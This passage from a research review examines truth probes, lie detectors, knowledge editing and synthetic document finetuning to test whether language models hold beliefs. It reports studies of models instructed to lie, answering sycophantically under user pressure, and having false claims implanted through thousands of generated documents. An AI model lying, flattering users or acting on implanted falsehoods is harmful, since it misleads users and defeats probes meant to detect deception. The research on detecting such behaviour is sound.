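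*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) takes the study to show that probes follow the instructed answer. That may be right, but the result can't show it, because the study trained a separate probe for each prompt. Under the deceptive prompt, the required label is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained only on that prompt could predict the label by tracking the truth and reversing it. If a single probe predicted the required label under both honest and deceptive prompts, it would be tracking the label, since the truth is the same under both. A simple way to decide is to apply the honest-prompt probe unchanged to the deceptive prompts and see whether it still ranks true statements above false ones.

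Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Between layers 10 and 16 of Llama, deceptive prompts changed these features far more than neutral prompts did. This result shows where the instruction has an effect, but not whether it changes what the model represents as true. The prompts also ask for either an honest or a dishonest character, and that difference alone could activate different features.

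### Conversations that still reversed the probe

To separate truth from the expected answer, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the general questions, still labelled with the real answers, to the probe's training data. They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation with another model about whether that model was conscious. In the other, the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

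The new probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general facts. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it became negative. The model's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% right | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
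| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakra result is the clearer of the two because the right answers are less contentious. A general tendency to agree can't explain it, since that would cancel out in the margin. The reversal also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, and it was present at nearly every layer where the probe could detect factuality. Gemma 3 12B showed a weaker reversal, and the 4B model showed little change.

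Fiction had much less effect. After the model had supposedly written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, its representations of related questions hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model also named Gemma had somewhat more effect, but far less than the conversations. Mentioning a claim at length is therefore not enough to reverse the probe.

In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing, and that its knowledge or beliefs have not fundamentally changed. The opposite-day control is consistent with this, because someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers, so a probe for what the speaker believes would pass the control just as well as a probe for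 truth. The two probes would give different results only when the speaker sincerely believes something false, as the assistant in the chakra conversation seems to.

### Fifteen historical personas

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black, found much less movement. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they compared false claims that people of the time believed with false claims on similar topics that those people would have rejected. For Darwin, the first group includes the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. Because all the claims are false, a difference between the two groups can't be due to truth.

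They trained the probe on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements and scaled it so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The table shows how far false claims moved towards "true" after three kinds of training. It also shows how often the model defended a false claim when challenged ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering another question. Sturgeon and colleagues adapted these two tests from work on implanting false facts.

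| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona finetuning used 300 questions with answers written in character. Character training starts from a short description of the persona's values and voice, trains the model to prefer answers that fit the description, and then trains the model on descriptions of itself as the persona. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of models trained on bad examples in one narrow area, here harmful medical advice, to behave badly in other areas.

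Persona finetuning changed what the model said far more than it changed the probe's scores. The model identified itself as the persona 98.4% of the time, but the persona's false beliefs averaged 0.43 on the probe's scale, compared with 0.86 for claims accepted both in the persona's time and today. The model also usually backed down from the false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character.

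The figures for the other two kinds of training are harder to compare. Sturgeon and colleagues describe +0.124 in one place as the shift from character training and in another as the gap between the two groups of false claims at layer 30. Their plain-text probe failed on chat-formatted statements at that layer. At layer 56, where it worked, the gap was +0.201 with a probe retrained on the new model, +0.04 with the original probe, and +0.39 with the original probe's direction and a recalibrated scale. The gap was positive each time, so the persona's beliefs seem to have moved towards "true", but its size depends heavily on the probe.

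The result for emergent misalignment is more robust, because the original probe showed an even larger shift than the retrained one. But +0.28 is the average for two kinds of claim, denials of historical atrocities and praise for their perpetrators. The shift for ordinary false facts was only 0.01. The 56% and 82% figures cover all 13 categories of claim tested, including ordinary facts. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, and the rates were not significantly higher in categories with larger shifts, so these models may simply be less willing to back down.

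On the probe's raw scale, persona prompts lowered the scores of the persona's false beliefs by an average of 0.86 less than those of other false claims, and this difference was in the same direction for all 15 personas. The prompts therefore affected the truth representation selectively, but they did not raise the persona's false beliefs to the level of true statements.

### Why the results differ

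The two experiments differ in almost every part of the measurement:

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on | Answers in chat format, with and without opposite day | Plain statements outside any chat |
| Read at | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn | The last word of a statement in the user's turn |
| Statements scored | Claims about the topic of the conversation | Claims typical of the persona's era, whether or not the persona has mentioned them |
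| Context | Exchanges in which the assistant endorses such claims | A persona prompt, biographical questions and answers, or finetuning |

Where the statement appears could explain much of the difference. If a model represents what each speaker believes, a statement in the user's turn should be represented as the user's belief, so the assistant's persona shouldn't make it look true. The persona should matter for an answer in the assistant's turn. However, Sturgeon and colleagues say their results didn't change significantly when they scored statements in the assistant's turn, so position can't be the whole explanation.

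A third experiment used both studies' main models and applied probes to the assistant's own answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. In their strictest test, they placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so that a probe couldn't just detect the prompt. The true answer was then out of character, while the false one was what the model would normally have said after that prompt.

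On Llama, the results depended heavily on the probe's training data. A probe trained on plain statements about cities and Spanish translations had an AUROC of 0.607. Presenting the same statements as the assistant's replies in a chat raised it to 0.885. Von Klinski and colleagues then also trained on questions about chemical symbols, with prompts that demanded the wrong answer, and reached 0.976. This last probe never scored below 0.900 on any of the three models, so it ranked the ordinary assistant's answers above the character's even under a persona prompt. Other published probes reversed, including one that reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?", which scored 0.328.

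The weak result for plain statements doesn't necessarily undermine Sturgeon and colleagues' work, because von Klinski and colleagues read that probe at layer 18. Sturgeon and colleagues had found that their probe fell to chance on chat-formatted text at layers 24 to 30 but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56.

The new probe's strong result matters more for the reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found. The result came partly from Gemma 3 27B, the model they used, and from the assistant's own answers, and the probe's training included prompts much like opposite day. So neither the model nor the position of the answer seems enough to cause a reversal. The main remaining differences are that Lampinen and colleagues used conversations in which the assistant had already committed to the claims, and that they scored one-word answers. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only a single question and answer,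 and suggest testing longer conversations.

The two answers in their comparison differ in style as well as truth. The assistant's reply about the Moon landing appeals to evidence and expert consensus, while the conspiracy theorist's says the landing was obviously faked. A probe might detect some of this difference in style. Rewriting both answers in the same voice would remove the problem.

von Klinski and colleagues also tested for other things a probe might track. In one test, the prompt requires an answer in square brackets, and the right answer breaks this rule while a wrong one follows it. The chat-trained probe that scored 0.885 on personas scored only 0.105 here, so it was following obedience to the instruction more than truth. In another test, a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt leaves her free to answer either way. The new probe was perfect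 on both tests, although it had the advantage of training on prompts that set truth against obedience. Passing such tests is no guarantee. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on them but scored 0.171 on the personas.

### Pressure from a user

When a user presses a model to agree, it is less clear whether a change in the probe's score would be a mistake. Ying and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct science and mathematics questions, along with the user's preferred answer and a biography of the user, for example someone with a PhD in mathematics. Probes trained on ordinary truths could hardly distinguish cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its original one, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

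Ying and colleagues call the changed answers sycophantic lies, which assumes that the model still believed its original answers. But a mathematician's opinion is evidence about mathematics. If the model had accepted it, the probe would score the changed answers about as high as the ones the model kept, and the AUROC would be about 0.5. A probe that fails in this setting would also produce this AUROC. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying the user's expertise while keeping the pressure constant. A model that updates on testimony should update more for a mathematician than for someone who merely wants a particular answer.

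Ying and colleagues also prompted a model to pretend to be dishonest and gave it true and false statements. They counted the true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on this and all their other data did well on all of it, which they take as evidence of a general truth direction. But with the dishonesty prompt, the probe had learned to score false statements as honest. It therefore can't be tracking literal truth, and may instead track whether a statement fits what the user expects of the speaker.

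Thresholds can also fail to carry over from one kind of pressure to another. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) trained a probe for sycophancy on prompts where the user suggested a wrong answer. With its original threshold, the probe performed no better than chance when the user objected after the model had answered, or argued for the wrong answer. A statement's score may therefore cross a fixed threshold under pressure only because the scale has shifted.

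### A test to separate the explanations

A change of belief could explain the chakra result, because the conversation contains many confident assertions. It would also explain why the model's answers changed along with the probe. But it doesn't explain the two-sided argument well. A person might be persuaded by each side in turn, but would be unlikely to change their mind every time they switched sides. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the assistant criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the margin also moved much of the way back, though it stayed below zero.

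The idea that the probe reads the current speaker's beliefs fits both findings and is the best explanation of the reversals. It also allows the representation to be propositional, with content such as "the assistant in this conversation believes that chakras are real". But it doesn't explain why von Klinski and colleagues' probe kept favouring the ordinary assistant's answers when the model played a flat-earther. A model may represent both what is true and what the speaker believes, and probes may pick up the two in different proportions.

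The steady scores for general facts show that the probe hadn't stopped working altogether, but there are signs that it partly failed. The exchange in which the assistant criticised itself lowered the margin on general facts too, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Contrast-consistent search was even less stable, and often did worse than chance on general facts after a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues also found that pushing activations along one direction made the model answer "yes" more often when there was no conversation, but "no" more often after the chakra conversation.

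To separate these explanations, researchers would need to independently vary the truth of a claim, the speaker's belief about it and the answer the prompt requires. They could train one probe on examples of every combination, freeze it, and apply it to long conversations about new topics. One conversation would support a false claim with strong evidence, while another would assert the same claim at equal length without support. At the end of each, a second speaker who had not accepted the claim would answer the same questions.

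| Comparison | The model's belief changed | The probe reads the speaker's belief | The probe has lost its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second speaker answers | The claim still scores as true | The score follows the second speaker's view | No stable pattern |
| Speaker must say the opposite of what they believe | The score stays the same | The score stays the same | The score may follow the required answer |
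| Evidence instead of assertion | The score rises more with evidence | The score depends on how far the speaker accepts the claim | The score may follow wording or length |
| New probe trained within the conversation on undisputed facts | It agrees with the frozen probe | It agrees if the speaker accepts those facts | It disagrees with the frozen probe |

The second speaker is the most informative part of this design, because without one, the scores can't clearly distinguish a change in the model's own belief from a representation of the speaker's belief. The two-sided argument came close to this test, but both speakers were language models arguing about their own consciousness, a question whose answer is disputed. Claims about chemistry or geography would be better, because the model's answers before the conversation would show which side it started on.

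## Editing one fact and checking what follows from it

A role-play prompt can change a probe's score without changing anything the model has stored. Knowledge editing changes the model's weights, so that it gives a new answer even when nothing in the prompt suggests it. If the model stores a fact as a proposition, it should be able to use the edited version as a premise, and its answers about what follows from that fact should change too. If it stores the fact only as a link between two names, an edit should change that link and any others stored in a similar way.

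### How a locate-and-edit method works

Researchers usually write a fact as an entity, a relation and an attribute, such as (Chrome, was developed by, Google). Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, use the example of replacing "Google" with "Apple". Their method, also called SUIT, is a locate-and-edit method, like ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. These methods find weights that seem to store the fact and change only those.

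Every layer of a language model contains a small network that processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, k, and multiplies k by a matrix of weights, W, to give an output, v. Locate-and-edit methods treat W as a memory that returns v when it receives k:

Wk = v.

The key k stands for the entity, Chrome, and the value v for the fact about it, that Google developed it. An edit takes three steps:

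1. Find the key. Researchers run the model on the name "Chrome" after various opening words, record k at the last token of the name, and take the average.
2. Find a new value. They add a vector to the model's activations at that token and adjust it gradually until the model completes "Chrome was developed by" with "Apple". This gives the new value, v*.
3. Change the weights. They calculate a matrix Δ for which (W + Δ)k = v*, and add it to W.

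The simplest solution is Δ = (v* − v)kᵀ / |k|². For any other key k′, the output then changes by

Δk′ = (v* − v) × (k · k′) / |k|².

Suppose the key for Chrome is (1, 0) and the key for Firefox is (0.6, 0.8). Then k · k′ is 0.6, and the value for Firefox moves 0.6 times as much as the value for Chrome, although the new fact has nothing to do with Firefox. The value for an entity with the key (0, 1) would not change. So the edit spreads to entities with similar keys, whether or not the new fact is relevant to them.

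The methods differ mainly in how they limit this spread. ROME edits one layer, while MEMIT divides the change among several layers and can edit many facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts Δ so that it has no effect on keys computed from unrelated knowledge. SUIT removes from k the features that many entities share, such as being a proper noun, and limits the change in value to two directions, one meant to raise the score of "Apple" and the other to lower the score of "Google". None of these methods takes into account what follows from the new fact.

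### What one edit should change

For the Chrome edit, some of the consequences are clear and others are not:

| After the edit | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should become true | Apple's products include Chrome | It restates the new fact from Apple's side |
| Should become true | The company that developed Chrome has its headquarters in Cupertino | It follows from the new fact and Apple's location |
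| Should stay true | Chrome is a web browser | It doesn't depend on who developed Chrome |
| Should stay true | Mozilla developed Firefox | It concerns another browser |
| Undetermined | Apple also developed Safari | Apple might not have needed two browsers |
| Undetermined | Google has never made a browser | Google might have made a different one |

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first broad test of such consequences, called ripple effects. Earlier benchmarks had mostly checked whether a model gave the new answer to reworded questions and whether its answers about unrelated facts stayed the same. The new benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, a public database of facts, along with 1,000 edits to randomly chosen Wikidata facts and 1,000 edits about popular entities.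 The recent facts are real, but the other edits are false, such as making London the capital of France. On average, each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions.

One edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The six criteria then require the following:

| Criterion | What the model should answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
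| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson (Prince's full name) include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Prince's siblings still include Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

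### Stating the fact worked better than editing it

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes, on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They counted only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. Even so, average accuracy was only 38–66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, but accuracy on logical generalization varied much more. For GPT-J edited with ROME, it was 53.8% on random facts and 5.5% on facts about popular entities, which have more connected facts to update.

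Among 200 failures of LLaMA after ROME edits, the model avoided answering in 45%, gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%, and repeated its old answer in only 20.5%. The edits had therefore changed many of the model's responses about related facts without making them correct. But avoiding an answer can be sensible if the edit undermines the old answer without supplying a new one.

Cohen and colleagues got the best results by putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the model's weights. On LLaMA, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME, averaged over the three sets of facts. On popular entities, LLaMA's logical generalization was 57.2% with the prompt and 22.0% with ROME.

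Some of this advantage may come from copying. If the prompt says that Carminowe is Prince's sibling, a model can name Carminowe's sibling by repeating the only other name in the prompt. The questions about professions are a better test, because the answer isn't in the prompt. LLaMA scored 74.8% on such questions about recent facts with the prompt and 47.8% with ROME. The larger GPT-NeoX did much better with the prompt than with ROME on popular entities (92.4% against 29.4%) but worse on recent facts (29.0% against 54.3%). So these models could often combine a fact in the prompt with facts they had stored, though not reliably.

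MQuAKE, a benchmark Zhong and colleagues released the same year, focuses on such multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts, as in "In which city does the developer of Chrome have its headquarters?" MQuAKE tests composition more directly than RippleEdits but leaves out most of the other criteria.

### Entailed facts in small models

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, had already tested entailment in models with about 100 million parameters. When a model wrongly rejected a claim such as "A viper is a vertebrate", they updated its weights until it accepted the claim, then checked whether it also accepted "A viper has a brain". Accuracy on the entailed statements rose from 58.3% to 75.5%, which is evidence that the updates carried over to those statements. The starting figure doesn't show that the models were inconsistent, because a model that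 doesn't take vipers to be vertebrates has less reason to think they have brains. The effect was fragile, since accuracy on entailed statements was at most 61% when the researchers made ten updates in a row.

Their other results look less like inference. A model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but before any updates, the models followed this kind of rule only 16.5% of the time. We would expect this if the models judged the two statements separately and accepted most claims like "A viper is a vertebrate".

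Updates also changed answers about facts that had no logical connection to the edit. In one dataset, the researchers changed an answer about a person, such as which award they had won, and then asked about something independent, such as where they had studied. With the best method, the second answer stayed the same only 47.9% of the time, compared with 63.5% for other facts. An association would produce this pattern, since the two facts share a name. But in another dataset, about 96% of correct answers stayed the same after an update, compared with only 75% of incorrect ones, so some of the changed answers probably involved facts the models had never learned properly.

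Hase and colleagues also reversed a model's answer to each of 10,444 statements in turn and recorded which other answers changed. They could see no reason why some statements affected each other and others didn't. When changing answer A changed answer B, and changing B changed C, changing A also changed C only 66.6% of the time in one dataset and 24.4% in another.

### Later methods write the consequences in

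Newer methods are better at protecting unrelated knowledge but still do poorly on logical generalization. Park and colleagues compared three of them on 100 RippleEdits edits about popular entities:

| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Compositionality II | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject aliasing | 0.131 | 1 | 1 |
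| Preservation | 0.074 | 1 | 1 |
| Relation specificity | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

Small differences in such tables mean little. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran the same kind of test on 100 popular edits and warns that the scores cover only edits that succeeded. The number of successful edits ranged from 18 to 99, so some methods were scored on different questions from others. The low scores for all three methods on logical generalization are more informative than the ranking.

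The zeros for Compositionality II fit how these methods work. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain the name "Prince", so the key the researchers edited may never appear. But this can't be the whole explanation, because MEMIT scored 21.2% on the same criterion when Cohen and colleagues used it on GPT-2.

Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) got better results in *ChainEdit* by editing the consequences too. They searched Wikidata for rules, such as "a person's mother is their father's spouse", and kept those the model labeled true or usually true. When an edit gives Alice a new father, their program queries the model for his spouse and writes the answer into the weights as Alice's new mother. On Llama-3-8B, this raised MEMIT's logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%, but the success rate of the original edit fell from 99.8% to 90.0%.

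Their results without ChainEdit are more informative about the model. Some questions depend on an intermediate fact the model may not know, such as who the new father is married to, so Dong and colleagues repeated the test using only questions for which the model knew that fact. Logical generalization for a variant of MEMIT was still 19.5%, compared with 71.0% with ChainEdit. The model had the new fact and the intermediate fact, and it accepted rules like the ones that connect them, but it rarely combined them. Stating the intermediate fact in the prompt raised logical generalization only to 33.1%, but it raised accuracy on the compositional questions from 33.2% to 68.4%.

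In ChainEdit, a program applied the rule and stored the conclusion as a separate edit, so ChainEdit's own high scores are not evidence that the edited model made the inference. A purely associative memory would also give the right answer if someone wrote in every link.

The same is true of a method that Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. For each edit, they list related facts that should change and others that should stay, then choose the new values for all the changing facts together before altering any weights. Choosing them together matters because one matrix has to produce them all. If two keys differ by 0.1 and their values by 10, the matrix must stretch the difference a hundredfold, which risks damaging other facts. The method therefore keeps values close together when their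 keys are close, and limits changes near the facts that should stay. It also rejects edits that look too risky (3.7% of them on LLaMA3).

On that model, its logical generalization was 72.1%, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier method. It was also better at preserving facts such as a person's other siblings (63.8% against 49.7%). These figures aren't comparable with the 0.19–0.26 that Park and colleagues found, because Huang and colleagues gave every method the related facts to edit. Even MEMIT scored 58.3% with those facts.

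Huang and colleagues tested five earlier editing methods on GPT-J before building their own. On average, edits correctly changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but also broke 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The damage was greater for facts whose keys were close to that of the edited fact. The edits were therefore poor at affecting only the facts that the new one bears on. The similar percentages don't mean that the edits ignored logic altogether, because changing a fact to one particular answer is harder than breaking it.

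### Ripples follow shared weights

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a property of the model that would predict which consequences follow. They used the gradient of an answer's probability, which records how much a small change in each weight would raise that probability. For a fact x with question q_x and answer a_x, and a related fact y, they define

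GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y)).

The gradient similarity of two facts is near 1 if the same changes to the weights make both more probable, and near 0 if the changes that do this for each fact have nothing in common. For example, the two facts might be that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of the United States and that he speaks English. Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, and found that related facts changed correctly more often when their gradients were similar to those of the edited fact. The correlation was as high as 0.85.

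We should expect some correlation whatever the model's knowledge is like. If an edit moved the weights a small distance η along the gradient of x, the probability of y would change by about

η ∇P(a_x | q_x) · ∇P(a_y | q_y),

which is proportional to GradSim when the gradients' lengths are fixed. ROME and MEMIT don't change the weights in exactly this way, but the reasoning suggests why similar gradients would go with similar changes. The correlation doesn't reveal why two facts share weights. They might do so because the model derives one from the other, or because the two often appeared together in its training text.

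The failures are better evidence for the associative explanation. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The likelihoods of the original and negated facts rose almost together, and their gradients were very similar. Qin and colleagues' abstract links the failures to low gradient similarity, but here high similarity caused the failure by spreading the answer to a sentence where it was wrong.

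The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. The gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edit's gradient than the one for the right answer, "Arabic", was. When the researchers edited a bilingual model in one language and asked about the fact in the other, the gradients had almost no similarity and the edit mostly failed to carry over. A person who learned that DiCaprio was Syrian would normally believe it in both languages. These results are what we'd expect if an edit strengthens links to a word and those links spread wherever the model shares weights. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations among the model's internal representations.

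Similar gradients may still be consistent with propositional structure. If a model infers someone's language from their citizenship, the weights behind the citizenship answer should also help produce the language answer, so the inference would itself make the gradients similar. Qin and colleagues also found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in facts that should have stayed the same, whereas an edit that simply spread through shared weights should disturb the most similar of these facts most. However, Huang and colleagues did find more damage near the edited key, which weakens this second argument.

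The negation result is also less damaging than it seems. Marks and Tegmark found that an unedited model also ignored "not", so editing may not be the cause. A model that completes a negated sentence wrongly may still represent "DiCaprio is not a citizen of Syria" as false, although Bao and colleagues found little sign of this ability when they probed Llama-2-7B. Repeating Qin and colleagues' test on a newer model, with a probe that handles negation, would show whether the edit changed how the model represents the negated statement's truth or only which word it predicts next.

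### When the right revision is undetermined

All these scores assume that researchers know what should follow from an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers often don't know this. If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Similarly, if the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they could live in many other places. Neither edit determines a single correct answer about Obama's nationality or the prime minister's address.

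Even the RippleEdits example has this problem. Cohen and colleagues say that giving Prince a new sibling, Carminowe, should leave Prince's mother unchanged, but under one of their rules, siblings have the same mother. So either Prince's mother or Carminowe's would have to change, unless they are half-siblings. Dong and colleagues found the same ambiguity with fathers. If A and B become siblings, either may have joined the other's family, and an edit that only makes them siblings doesn't determine which. ChainEdit stores both possible revisions and lets the user choose.

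Many other consequences are only probable. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, a rational person should adjust how likely they think it is to be venomous, but few people could say by how much, and experts may reasonably disagree. The right adjustment also depends on what else someone believes, so researchers would need to know a model's other beliefs before they could call a surprising answer irrational. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also includes no source, and a person would normally consider the source when deciding how far to trust the claim.

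This objection applies most strongly to tests that demand one answer to an open question. It is a weak defense of a model that accepts the Chrome edit but still gives Google's headquarters as the location of Chrome's developer.

Hase and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building a small world in which the right probabilities are known. They took names and relations from Wikidata and made some properties depend on others. For example, someone who studied at a particular school of architecture is likely, but not certain, to be an architect. They then generated sentences about this world, with some noise, and trained a language model on them from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. After each edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability an ideal reasoner would assign to every related fact.

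Suppose 70% of the school's graduates are architects and only 5% of other people are. If an edit firmly establishes that someone studied there, and nothing else is known about their job, the probability that they are an architect should rise to about 70%. If a language model's probability stayed at 5%, the edit would have changed the fact about the person's education without updating their likely job. In the experiments, the language model's probabilities consistently differed from the ideal ones, and edits generalized poorly to related facts.

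This result is stronger evidence of failure than a low RippleEdits score, because ambiguous questions can't explain it. But a model that has seen only formulaic sentences about an invented world may never have learned to revise facts in light of others, so we can't infer from this result whether a large model trained on ordinary text could do it.

### A crude method or missing links?

Hase and colleagues point out several possible reasons why a model may not update the beliefs that follow from an edited fact. The editing method may be flawed, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating the people who wrote its training text, who don't share one set of beliefs. They also doubt that a few training steps on one sentence would engage any ability the model has to revise its beliefs, since nothing in that procedure requires the model to revise them.

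There is good evidence that the editing methods are crude. An edit adjusts the weights until the model produces a particular word after a particular phrase. If a surgeon rewired a few neurons so that someone answered "Apple" when asked who developed Chrome, we wouldn't conclude from their other answers that all their beliefs were associations. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* found that editing weights consistently damages models' core abilities, and that simply retrieving relevant information worked better in every condition tested. This result and the success of stating new facts in the prompt suggest that models can use new information much better than the edits allow.

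A model might reason well about facts in its prompt but hold its parametric knowledge as separate associations, with no inferential links between them. The best evidence for this is the 19.5% that Dong and colleagues measured when the model already knew the intermediate facts. The problem also extends beyond locate-and-edit methods. In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, a lighter form of it, reached only 16.5–23.7% on the full set of questions, although they too trained the model to give just one new answer.

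The tests also gave the models little chance to reason. Cohen and colleagues allowed at most 20 tokens for an answer, and Qin and colleagues allowed 15. A person who learns a new fact may work out some of its consequences only when a question makes them relevant. A stored fact has to be available as a premise to count as a proposition, but its consequences don't all have to be in memory already. Researchers could test whether an edited fact is available as a premise by letting the model write out its reasoning. If the model recalled that Apple developed Chrome and that Apple is in Cupertino, then gave the right city, it would have used the edited fact as a premise. If it wrote down both facts and still gave Google's headquarters, the method alone could no longer explain the failure.

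Most of these experiments measure a model's answers rather than its truth representations, and the two may not change together. An edit that makes a model name Apple as Chrome's developer might leave the truth score of "Google developed Chrome" as high as before. Persona finetuning, similarly, changed what a model said more than how it scored on a probe. AlphaEdit's poor results on tests of how deeply a model holds an implanted claim also suggest this could happen. To find out, researchers could train a truth probe before the edit, freeze it, and score the statements about Chrome and its developer afterwards. Because the edit changes the activations at the word "Chrome", it might shift the score of any sentence that mentions the browser. Researchers would also need to score statements such as "Chrome is a web browser" and "Chrome is a spreadsheet", whose scores should stay as far apart as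 they were before the edit.

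## Teaching a false fact through documents and testing how deeply it is held

An edit that makes a model say "Apple" after "Chrome was developed by" provides no reason to think the claim is true. Models learn most facts from many texts, which often include reasons and consequences. Synthetic document finetuning imitates this by training a model on thousands of generated texts that all treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims, then tested both the models' behaviour and their truth representations.

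### Forty thousand documents about a claim

Their running example is the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe a world in which the claim is true, in several paragraphs that include background, supporting reasons and likely consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document (such as textbooks and news articles), propose specific documents of each type, write them and revise them. This gives 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
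3. Add 40,000 ordinary web texts, and put the same short marker at the start of every synthetic document.
4. Train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict the documents and web texts, but not the marker.

Describing a whole world makes it clearer which other facts should change. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, the length of a year might or might not change, and the description can specify which. The web texts and the marker in the third step limit how often models bring up the implanted topic in answers to distantly related questions. Those mentions look purely associative, because models sometimes named the claim when asked what *false* information they had recently learned, but did so about as often when asked for *true* information.

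Slocum and colleagues grouped the claims by how plausible they were:

| Class | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it, because its training text ends earlier |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | What really happened |
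| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical facts that count against it |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

The cake claim belongs to the egregious class. The researchers also tried prompting and AlphaEdit for comparison. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the best one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence edits, such as changing 350°F to 450°F.

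### Using the claim in other tasks

If a model has learned only to answer "450°F" to questions about cakes, the claim shouldn't affect much else. To test this, Slocum and colleagues gave models practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and asked about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from several assumptions. One estimate was of how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

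Prompted and document-trained models both used the implanted claims in all three kinds of test, though less reliably in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed. Claims taught through English documents also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so the models learned more than a link between English words. Locate-and-edit changes, by contrast, mostly failed to transfer between languages.

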